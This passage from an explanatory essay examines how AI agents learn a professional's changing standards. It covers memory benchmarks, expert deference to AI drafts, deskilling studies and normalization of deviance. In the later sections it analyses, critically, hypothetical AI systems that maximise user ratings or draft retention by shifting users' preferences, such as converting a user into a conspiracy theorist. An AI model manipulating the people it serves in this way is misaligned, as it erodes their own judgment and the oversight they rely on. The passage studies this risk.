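Merging can also damage retention. A single email revealed that one simulated user preferred in-depth technical white papers. SimpleMem answered correctly for three quarters, but the email dropped out of the results as records about workshops and cooking accumulated, and by the fifth quarter the answer no longer mentioned white papers. The lawyer's rule about foreign-currency caps could be lost in the same way, since a summary of a thousand clauses has little room for ten unusual ones. For a professional's standards, storing the new statement separately from the old one and dating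 both seems safer than letting the system blend them.

### When nobody states the change

So far, the expert has said what she now wants, but often only an event implies it. The lawyer might mention that the company has just lost money over a leak without adding that she now wants exceptions. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer what someone now wants from such an event.

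They first measured how often events change what people prefer. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether it had happened and rated the six again.

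The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. About 17.5% of events met this threshold (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. The share rises to 46% with a two-point cutoff and falls to 7% with a four-point cutoff.

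Some of these moves must be mere inconsistency. The main estimate left out planned events that didn't happen, which could have shown how often ratings jump without an event. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Their taste in restaurants may shift more easily than a lawyer's view of liability. Still, the study establishes that large moves within two weeks are fairly common, and the researchers used it to set the rate of change in their simulation.

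The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations averaging 163,000 tokens. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup asks for comfort in the form of stories. After later events, including a fire at the restaurant, the owner prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, the owner asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan. Another is a story, which fits the old preference, and the other three fit neither preference. Whenever the user expressed an old preference in earlier conversations, one of the options matches it, so the researchers can see whether a wrong answer comes from relying on that outdated preference.

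They tested 25 models. The figures are the percentage of all questions answered correctly, where a random guess would score 20%.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (47.8), Claude Opus 4 (45.1), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34.0), Claude 3.5 Haiku (32.5), Claude Sonnet 4 (32.2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.8), Claude Haiku 4.5 (23.0) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2), Gemini 3 Pro (40.9), Gemini 3 Flash (25.8), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (22.8), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash (15.7), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1) |
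| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6), GPT-4.1 (19.5), o3 (16.5), o1 (16.0), o4-mini (15.3), o3-mini (14.9), GPT-5 (13.5), GPT-5 mini (12.5) |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history. This filter removed nine tenths of the candidates and is why a model can score below chance. With a looser filter, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

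All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Most of that excess comes from the conversations written by o3, one of three language models used to write the benchmark. The figure was 38.2% for o3's conversations, and 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two sets. The tendency to fall back on an old preference therefore looks weaker than the headline result suggests, though the gap in accuracy was about the same in all three sets of conversations.

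### One sentence that states the change

A further test helps explain the cause. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one describing the event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user said that the preference had changed and what it was now.

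| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant didn't help. Stating the change in a sentence added 22 points for one model and 11 for the other. On questions where the event was the only sign of a change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2%, about the same as guessing, and 46.8% with the sentence added. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

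People could usually make the inference. Three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference on 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier because they knew which preference to consider. Newer models seem to be getting better at this. Gemini 4 Argon did far better on the sample than GPT-6 Astra and was right nearly two thirds of the time even with the full history.

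In the last row of the table, the models used notes they had written under an instruction to record any preference that had changed and why. They still did worse with the notes than with the conversations, and a rule file carries the same risk. If the model misses an implication while writing, it leaves out the clue it would need to answer a later question.

### Missing evidence or a missed conclusion

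Xie and colleagues seem to disagree with this. They examined 300 failures for each combination of memory system and task, and found that in more than 93% the evidence cited with the answer was irrelevant, incomplete or ambiguous. They conclude that a better memory would help far more than a better answering model. But in the 200-question test, GPT-6 Astra was wrong nearly three quarters of the time even when it had all the relevant evidence.

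Both can be true, because a correct answer requires both the evidence and the right conclusion from it. Suppose a memory delivers the right evidence for 40% of questions, and the model draws the right conclusion from it half the time. The model then answers 20% of questions correctly. The evidence is missing for 60% of all questions, so memory accounts for three quarters of the failures. But a perfect memory would raise accuracy only to 50%. Xie and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest thing that went wrong, so when evidence was missing, their classification doesn't show whether the model would have used it well.

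The two studies also distinguish memory failures from inference failures differently. Suppose a memory system returns the lawyer's remark about the costly leak but nothing about exceptions. *DynamicMem* classifies failures by whether the cited evidence establishes the right answer. A strict reader would say it doesn't here and classify this as a memory failure. *HorizonBench* counts the same failure as a missed inference.

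Missing evidence is a problem in *HorizonBench* too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about ten points lower on changed preferences when it was given ten turns picked by a keyword search instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the event that changed the preference for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random draw would have. A message about a new job or an illness shares few words with a question about how to phrase advice.

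A written statement of the change addresses both problems, because a search can find it and the model doesn't have to infer it. But someone has to write it at the time, and the experiment with notes suggests that a model can't yet do this reliably on its own. It is safer for the model to draft the rule and ask the expert to confirm it.

### Rules that wait for a retraction

This makes *TellOnce*'s removal policy harder to defend for a person whose standards drift. Requiring an explicit retraction protects a rule from careless acceptances and from a language model's guesses. It also keeps the lawyer's rule on notice periods in place through December, when she stops checking them without meaning to abandon the rule. But if she stops caring about some other fault for good reasons and never says so, the rule against it stays in place indefinitely.

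Suppose the file holds 40 rules, a tenth of the still-valid rules lapse each year, and she announces one lapse in four. After three years, 37 rules remain in the file, and about eight of them no longer reflect her standard. Better compliance makes these stale rules more harmful, because a checker that enforces them sends back drafts she would have accepted. An agent that often ignored its rules would often ignore the stale ones too.

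We don't know how often experts announce such changes. The users in these studies were mostly simulated, and none of the studies followed a professional's standards through a year of work. The real people were a handful of coding-agent users and the 160 survey participants, who rated everyday preferences. Online behaviour suggests that people state few of their preferences. In the social-media records behind *PersonaMem-v3*, only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as a like or a comment, and the rest were actions like scrolling past.

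*PersonaMem-v3* treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. It accepts a lasting preference only when explicit signals, which count one point each, reach a score of 20. A short-term interest needs only 3. A similar count could be used to mark a rule in a rule file as doubtful without removing it. The data-breach exception comes up often enough to be contradicted 20 times in under a month. Asking the lawyer would be much quicker for a rule as rarely used as the foreign-currency one.

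## How a model in use can keep an expert in old practice

The methods described so far treat the lawyer's decisions as evidence of her own standard, but once an agent drafts first, her decisions also reflect the agent's standard. The agent drafts to her old standard, she accepts a draft that is good enough, and the system records her acceptance as new evidence that she still holds that standard. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which the model's training data depend on decisions that people based on its earlier predictions.

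### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose the lawyer's lowest acceptable cap rises from 100% of annual value to 110%, while the agent still drafts at 100%. After each case, the model closes a tenth of the gap between its figure and the one she signs. If she always replaces the draft figure with her own, 0.9ⁿ of the error remains after n cases, so about half is gone after 7.

Now suppose the draft pulls her, so that the figure she signs is 80% draft and 20% her own view. On the first case, she changes 100% to 102% and lets it go. If m is the model's figure, e her own standard and y the figure she signs, then

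y = 0.8m + 0.2e

new m = m + 0.1(y − m) = m + 0.02(e − m)

The model now closes only 2% of the real gap with each case, so halving the error takes 34 cases. At two such clauses a week, that takes four months instead of about one.

Her own standard may move too. If each draft brings it 2% of the way towards the draft, then

new e = e − 0.02(e − m)

At every step the model rises by as much as she falls, so they meet halfway, at 105%. The gap halves every 17 cases, twice as fast as when only the model moved. Half of the convergence comes from her, so a developer who judged the model by her shrinking edits would overestimate how quickly it was learning.

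Yes-or-no verdicts can keep the model from ever learning the expert's new standard. After the ruling, the lawyer would return 88% of the clauses that lack only the data-breach exception if she judged them alone. Suppose the agent recommends signing them, and she goes along with it in half the cases she would otherwise return. She then returns 44%, which is less than half, so a model that averages her whole record will keep recommending that she sign, however many clauses she reviews.

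If the agent had started by recommending returns and the lawyer deferred to it equally often, she would return 94%, and that recommendation would also be stable. She would therefore confirm either recommendation without any change in her standard. A forgetting factor of 0.95 helps because it makes the estimate so noisy that a chance run of returns soon pushes it past 50%, after which the agent switches to recommending returns and continues to do so.

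If the expert adds nothing, a generative model can get worse, even though by the arithmetic above it would stay the same. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained models on the models' own chest X-ray reports. By the fourth generation, agreement with the original readings was essentially random, and the share of reports calling an image normal had risen from 40.1% to 95.2%.

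### How much of a draft survives

The 80% in the example is an assumption, and real figures for how much of a draft people keep vary widely. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, describe a system from their own company that has every part of the loop. It drafts notes on patient visits, learns from each clinician's edits and signed notes, and bases the next draft partly on what the clinician signed last time. Across more than a million visits, clinicians kept 97.99% of the drafted text.

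Kang and Zhang use this retention rate both to train the system and to measure its success. This is risky because retention rises whether the model learns the clinicians' standards or the clinicians settle for the model's. They propose checking for high retention combined with almost no review time, but they publish no review times. They also concede that some retained text is material carried forward from earlier notes, which clinicians do not always read.

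Other clinicians edit more. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classes 84.5% of 207 clinicians as moderate editors, who left only 5.5% of sections unchanged. A developer therefore can't use a study of other experts to determine how much one expert edits.

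An average can also combine two kinds of behaviour. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed security analysts who closed 108 tickets using AI drafts. The median report reused 96.7% of the draft, but when analysts rejected a draft, they usually started from scratch. This pattern is easier to learn from than a steady 80% pull towards the draft, because the draft has little influence on the rewritten reports and the developer can give them more weight.

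Comparing people's edited work with what they write alone is a better test of a draft's influence than measuring how much of the draft they keep, since they also keep sentences they would have written themselves. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors' answers to patients' questions averaged 90 characters when they wrote unaided and 335 when they edited an AI draft. The longer answers may be better, and the doctors may have lacked only the time to write them. Still, an agent trained on the edited answers would infer that these doctors want answers almost four times as long as the ones they write unaided.

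Expertise seems to offer some protection against accepting a model's text as it stands. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who did not know where an abstract came from edited AI-written ones less than human-written ones, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability, but authors with doctorates edited the AI-written ones more. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers expected.

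### Whether experts defer more over time

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at one American health system before and after it introduced an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. The tool's core function stayed the same, so most of the drop probably came from the radiologists, although the mix of people reading the scans also changed.

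The fall could mean that radiologists had learned the flags were usually right, that they had stopped checking, or that agreeing felt safer if a patient later sued. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. The share of scans in which radiologists diagnosed a clot hardly changed, at 10.1% before the tool and 10.3% after. The convergence also partly reversed. Among the radiologists who disagreed most in a given year (the 95th percentile), the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% in two years, then rose to about 50% by year five.

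People don't necessarily edit AI drafts less over time either. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' first two months of using a Swedish AI scribe, which drafts notes from the conversation, with their later use. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds at first and 84.5 seconds later, and clinicians edited 42.4% of notes in the tool at first and 41.2% later. Some of the researchers work for the vendor, and clinicians may have edited or discarded the remaining notes elsewhere. Clinicians may also have changed what they corrected while spending the same time editing. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that everyone gradually stops checking.

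### Endoscopists without their AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what experts do when the AI is switched off, which none of the studies above shows. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

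The share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. In the later months, the rate with the AI on was 25.3%, also below the old unassisted rate, but that difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

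Critics mainly object that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, but thinks their habits could have changed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

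A detection rate alone also can't show whether the endoscopists got worse at telling harmful spots from harmless ones or began to require stronger evidence before removing a spot. Telling these apart requires knowing how many harmless spots they removed, which the study did not report.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. In their trial, 13 Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI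 was on, but had no significant gain or loss once it was off.

The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested people after removing the AI, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days, so any effect may fade once the AI is gone. The outcome measures also differed, since the Norwegian one ignored polyps under 5 mm. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents another study as encouraging because unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But that study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary learning over such a period could mask a loss of skill.

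The lawyer's position is closer to the Polish one, because she would judge a few clauses alone while the agent drafted the rest. Her unassisted decisions might be less careful than before she had the agent. The only evidence for this is one disputed study of spotting things on a moving image, and its result may not carry over to reading contracts.

### Handing over the easy cases

An agent also affects what the expert learns by deciding which cases reach her. Suppose that 80 of every 100 clauses have nothing wrong and 20 have a low cap, and that the agent signs off 60 of the 80 by itself. The lawyer then sees 40 clauses, half of them with a low cap. If her standard stays the same, she returns 43% of the clauses she sees, up from 24%. Her threshold may then shift too, as in the experiments on prevalence.

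A bigger problem is that the agent uses her old standard to decide which clauses are easy. Before the ruling, a clause that lacked only the data-breach exception counted as faultless. Each month 25 such clauses arrive, and if the agent signs off three quarters of them, she sees about six. If it signs off all of them, she never makes the correction that would reveal her new standard, and no detector or forgetting factor can make up for the missing verdicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls the general case a sampling feedback loop, which can eventually remove whole groups from the training data.

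The remedy is to send her a random sample of the clauses the agent would have signed. If she reviews one in ten of the 60, she reads 46 clauses instead of 40, so reviewing the sample uses about a tenth of the time the delegation saved.

### Judging before the draft, or without one

The most direct way to weaken the loop is to get some decisions that the draft could not have influenced. The developer can leave some cases entirely without assistance. In the example with caps, if the lawyer moves towards the draft only when she sees one, and the model learns from every case, the point where the two meet depends on the share of unassisted cases:

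| Cases without a draft | Where she and the model meet | Share of her change that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 106.1% | 61% |
| 1 in 5 | 106.9% | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 108.6% | 86% |

A small sample is therefore much better at revealing the loop than at stopping it.

The main drawback of leaving some cases unassisted is the extra time. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported spending an average of 26.25 minutes reading and reporting a CT scan without AI and 13.13 minutes with it. If the agent likewise halves a 20-minute review, leaving two of the lawyer's 20 weekly clauses unassisted adds 20 minutes to her week. The added time is smaller where the AI saves less. According to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026), clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient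 time. Leaving one visit in ten unassisted would add less than two minutes over the same eight hours.

Unassisted work may also be worse. In the Polish study's later months, endoscopists found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred with the AI off than with it on, a gap that chance could explain. In a letter to the journal about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that people can safely move effort from a task the AI does reliably to other tasks, as long as they keep the skills they need when the AI fails.

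The developer should choose the unassisted cases at random. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied emergency departments where clinicians chose when to use an AI scribe. Patients in the most urgent category made up 1.0% of the visits with AI notes and 1.9% of those without. If the lawyer likewise handled the hardest contracts without the model's drafts, her unassisted work would look stricter even if the drafts had no influence on her.

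A less time-consuming version is to have her record a verdict and a figure before the draft appears. She still gets the draft note, so she loses only part of the time saving. The developer also gets her answers on the same clause before and after she sees the draft, and the difference measures how much the draft influenced her. This measurement is probably too low, because someone who has just committed to an answer may stick to it to stay consistent. Neither version undoes a shift that has already happened. If drafts have brought her standard down to 105%, she will write 105% unaided. The next section covers whether 105% or 110% should count.

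### Logs that record where a decision came from

The system can label each entry in the record by whether the lawyer decided without a draft, edited the draft, accepted it after opening it, or accepted it unopened, and give the labels different weights. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this idea in a simulation where people repeat an AI model's reports back to it without adding new evidence, and do so more often when the model is confident. Models trained to give these repeated reports less weight had 65% to 91% less drift and error. But the simulated people never added views of their own, as the lawyer does when she edits a draft.

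Discarding all the work she did with a draft would therefore be a mistake. If one case in ten is unassisted and the model learns only from those, halving its error takes 69 cases, compared with about 24 when it also learns from her edits. If the drafts are also shifting her own standard, she and the model would converge only about a third of the way from the old standard to the new.

It is better to scale the edits up. If the draft supplies 80% of the figure she signs, her own view is

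e = m + (y − m)/0.2

so an edit from 100% to 102% becomes an estimate of 110%. The cost is noise, because a one-point slip in an edit becomes a five-point error. The formula also fails when she accepts a draft without reading it, and the developer needs the unassisted cases to estimate the 80% in the first place.

The labels take little space to store. Kashiouris and colleagues could compare each clinician's AI-assisted and ordinary notes because the hospital's data recorded which were which. Finer labels are harder to interpret. In the study of blood clots, radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence least often and those who looked most often both agreed with its positive findings about 81% of the time, while those in between agreed 91% of the time. The researchers suggest that those who looked least were bypassing the tool and those who looked most were vetting it. Logging how long an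 expert looks at each draft would help to tell such people apart, but it is surveillance that the expert may reasonably refuse.

### Alternative drafts and review dates

The agent can also offer the expert two drafts, such as one with a cap of 100% and one with 110%, in random order and without recommending either. Her choice gives preference tuning a direct comparison, and the old standard no longer has the advantage of being the default. However, she has to read two drafts, and the developer has to guess which feature may have changed. The pair can also make her standard appear to have changed when it has not. If her standard is still 100% and she is drawn towards the midpoint of the two drafts as strongly as she was towards a single draft, she will sign 104%. Paired drafts are therefore best kept for features where a detector or an unassisted case already suggests a change.

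The developer can set a review date for each written rule. If the lawyer reviews 40 rules every six months and spends two minutes on each, this takes her less than three hours a year. But if she stops agreeing with a rule at a random time between reviews, it stays in force for another three months on average. She may also approve a rule's wording as readily as she approves a passable draft. The developer can reduce that risk by showing her two or three recent clauses that the rule affects and asking for her verdict on them before she sees the rule, but this takes longer.

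A missed review should not delete the rule, or one missed in the December rush would remove the rule on notice periods.

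## What distinguishes an improvement in standards from erosion

The lawyer's response to the court ruling and her December shortcut look much alike in her record. In each case, her return rate on one kind of clause changes a lot while her other verdicts stay the same. Hidden repeats would confirm both changes, and a drift detector would flag both. The ruling made her stricter and the rush made her more lenient, but a stricter standard isn't always better. If a new statute had made notice periods under 30 days unenforceable, a careful lawyer would have stopped returning clauses for that fault, and w₃ would have fallen from 3 to 0, as it did in the rush.

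The same ambiguity appears in the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues. Two groups, together 196 of the 404 participants, tended to rely on fewer of the patients' eight features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and saving effort, in which case a model should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices are the better guide.

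Carroll and colleagues describe two invented cases. An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he rates being converted at −100 and being left alone at 10; afterwards, he rates them at 100 and −100. An AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch, which she hates while she is tired but wants once she has energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, yet many people would go by Bob's ratings from before the change and Diana's from after it. No rule that uses only the ratings can give both answers, so a developer also needs to know how the change came about.

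### How a shortcut becomes normal

Erosion can start because a shortcut usually does no visible harm. Suppose an unchecked notice period loses the company a claim in one contract out of 200. If the lawyer skips the check on 50 contracts, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.995⁵⁰ = 78%. If the shortcut were harmless, it would be 100%. Fifty contracts without a lost claim therefore raise the odds that the shortcut is harmless by a factor of only 1.3, although they may feel like proof to her. The factor is even smaller if lost claims take years to surface.

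Then the baseline moves. Suppose she still reads notice periods but objects only when one is more than 10% shorter than the shortest she has recently accepted. She could go from accepting 30 days to 27, then to about 24, and reach about 14 after seven such steps. If she compared each period with the original 30 days, she would object at the second step.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in a 1996 book on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Booster rocket seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each safe landing made the damage look more tolerable. In Vaughan's account, as *Adverse Moral Selection* (Nikolic, 2026) summarizes it, people gradually redefine an unsafe practice as normal when no catastrophe follows. The ethicist John Banja applied the idea to health care. In Nikolic's summary,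 serious departures from standards there can last for years, until people no longer see them as wrong, and they typically come from pressure to perform and rarely from malice.

*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues, 2022) draws on 165 interviews in three hospitals. One clinician, who had moved from elsewhere, at first found the hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. After a while, the clinician said, you just accept that this is how it works.

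*Know Your Client and Know Your Team* describes a model by Richard Cook and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in which safe work lies within economic, workload and performance boundaries. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people away from the first two and towards the limit of acceptable performance. Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024), in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, add that without continual assessment, nobody knows how close that limit is until it is too late. Rasmussen called this movement *migration*, and according to *Designing System Reforms*, it causes accidents when it wears away existing safeguards.

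How long the pressure lasts also matters. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, drawing on work by René Amalberti and colleagues, describes staff who at first know they are departing from recommended practice and may return to it when the pressure eases. If the pressure continues, the workaround becomes entrenched. A lawyer who skips a check during a three-week rush in December is therefore more likely to resume it than one whose rush runs into the spring.

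These accounts describe organisations, and parts of them apply only to groups. A lone expert has no colleagues whose silence makes a shortcut seem acceptable. But a run of uneventful outcomes, a shifting baseline and a heavy workload can all affect one person. One person can also fail to see a shortcut as a choice. *Tools for the investigation of adverse events* reports that many professionals don't regard routine rule-bending as intentional. Nikolic writes that an individual clinician can stop responding to bad practice by becoming numb after repeated distress or by switching off self-criticism.

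A lone expert is worse off than a group in one respect, because no newcomer arrives to look at the standards afresh. An unchanged copy of the model from the lawyer's first year could partly fill that role.

The best-known cases come from investigations of disasters, so they don't show how often similar shortcuts turn out to be harmless.

### Departures that show skill

Departing from a written procedure is not always a lapse, because the people who write procedures can't foresee every case. *Compliance and initiative* describes workers preparing radioactive medicines who had to add their own practices, such as cutting grooves in certain vials, to deal with leaks and other surprises. They could describe some of this skill only as a matter of touch.

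*Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* notes that people in pharmacies sometimes break procedures with good intentions. Safety-I defines safety as the absence of accidents, so a departure from procedure looks like a risk. Safety-II looks at how people make work succeed in varying conditions, which often includes adapting the procedure. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team* warns that very tight rules for nurses can lead to more violations because they leave too little room for judgment.

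Jabin (2026), in *Why digital health fails silently*, holds that the same adaptation can do good and harm. A workaround for a badly designed computer system keeps care going but hides the fault from anyone who could fix it. So the company's playbook can't be used to tell whether the lawyer's change was an improvement. She is using her judgment if she skips the notice period only when the company has its own system for catching claims within days, but probably not if she skips it because it's late in the day.

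### Tests of a legitimate change

One possible test is whether the expert can give a reason for the change. The lawyer can give one for the data-breach exception but not for the notice periods. But people can invent reasons afterwards, and by January she might say that suppliers never enforce notice periods. One senior leader told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that it was hard to resist explaining away a colleague's conduct with "They're just tired", and people can excuse themselves in the same way. Good changes can also fail the test. The workers who judged by touch could not fully explain what they were doing, and a lawyer with twenty years' experience may start sending back a certain phrasing before she can say what is wrong with it.

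A stronger test is whether she would endorse the change on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* makes reflective endorsement one of its conditions for acceptable change, and its account of preferences as layered helps explain why. In December the lawyer wants to clear her desk, but she also has a longer-term commitment to protecting the company, and reflecting gives her a chance to put that commitment first.

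However, reflection comes after the change and may be a product of it. The paper reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly when their initial preference was weak. After a year of skipping notice periods, the lawyer might sincerely believe they don't matter, just as Bob would endorse his conversion.

The same problem arises in the ethics of nudging, or steering people's choices without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person nudged judges afterwards that they are better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation, and proposes that the person should approve both before and after. Requiring both approvals protects Bob but can block real learning. A newly qualified lawyer may think it pedantic to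 return a clause for being hard to read, and change her mind only after years of disputes over such clauses. She would have refused that change beforehand, and hearing about the disputes might not have persuaded her.

A more concrete test is whether new information prompted the change. The ruling clearly counts as new information, but so do the fifty uneventful contracts. They are relevant, and the lawyer's mistake would be to conclude too much from them. An expert can also improve without learning any new fact, for example by noticing that she has treated two equivalent clauses differently for years and settling on one way to treat them.

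A change passes the remaining test if fatigue, pressure or the agent was not its only cause. The December shortcut fails this test, but a useful discovery might fail it too. In the simulated emergency room described earlier, nurses under time pressure gave less weight to heart rate without a significant change in accuracy. *From Threatening Chaos to Temporary Order through a Complex Process of Adaptation*, a study of intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, finds that improvised changes made it possible to care for patients at all, although relying on individuals to adapt was fragile. If a rush forces the lawyer to drop a check and she later finds that it never caught anything, her finding justifies the change even though pressure started it.

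The same distinction applies to the agent's influence. If the agent alerts her to the ruling, it changes her standard by giving her a good reason. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which can change people's views while leaving them their own. A convenient draft gives no argument, so its pull on her is neither rhetoric nor inquiry.

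*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses working criteria for when an AI has distorted someone's values. The user has to connect their regret or discomfort to something the AI said or did. A user who feels "talked into" a moral position meets this requirement, but one who only mentions questioning their values lately does not. The requirement keeps the AI from being blamed for every change of mind, but it would miss the lawyer, because she neither noticed nor regretted that the drafts had lowered her minimum acceptable cap from 110% to 105%.

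Some philosophers instead judge the process by whether the person steered the change and could have stopped it. This explains much of what is wrong with the December shortcut, since she could hardly reverse a change she had not noticed. But someone in full control can still freely choose a bad standard.

No single test is enough, but the tests fail in different cases, so they are more informative together. If the lawyer keeps a change after she has rested, seen the relevant facts and worked for a while without the agent, the change is hard to call erosion, though the new standard may still be bad. In *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, a junior doctor describes putting in central lines, tubes that run into a large vein, while wearing no protective clothing except gloves, because one consultant insisted on it. That consultant's standard may never have slipped,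 and he might defend it to anyone.

### Earlier selves, later selves and the profession

Even after deciding what kind of change has occurred, the developer has to choose whose standard the agent should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Applied to the lawyer, they are:

| Objective | Whose standard judges the agent's work | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
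| Real-time | Hers at each moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end of the period | Any influence counts as success if she ends up content |
| Initial | Hers at the start | It locks in the standard from before the ruling |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | It accepts erosion that would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, with no influence on how it changes | It may leave the agent almost nothing to do |
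| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Influence can pay off even in one step |
| Privileged | One chosen standard, such as that of her rested and informed self | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | All her possible standards, each of which must rate the agent at least as good as no agent | Often only inaction qualifies |

Serving the current self is riskier than it sounds, because a system can gain by changing that self. Over three steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30, so a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him. An agent that only imitates the lawyer's decisions does not plan ahead like this, but one trained to maximise the share of its drafts she keeps has a similar incentive to change her standards.

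Serving the earlier self also carries a risk, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Periodic retraining may not help, because he will keep asking for the same thing. An earlier self can also be wrong about what it wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but an assistant that helped him become one would make him miserable because he would hate the life.

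Pettigrew proposes that a person deciding on their own behalf take a weighted average of what their different selves value. Carroll and colleagues think this is progress but ask how anyone would set the weights. A crude version for the lawyer shows another difficulty. She gives notice periods a weight of 3 for most of the year and 0 in December, so counting the two selves equally gives an average of 1.5. The agent would recommend returning 38% of the clauses whose only fault is a short notice period, which neither self wants.

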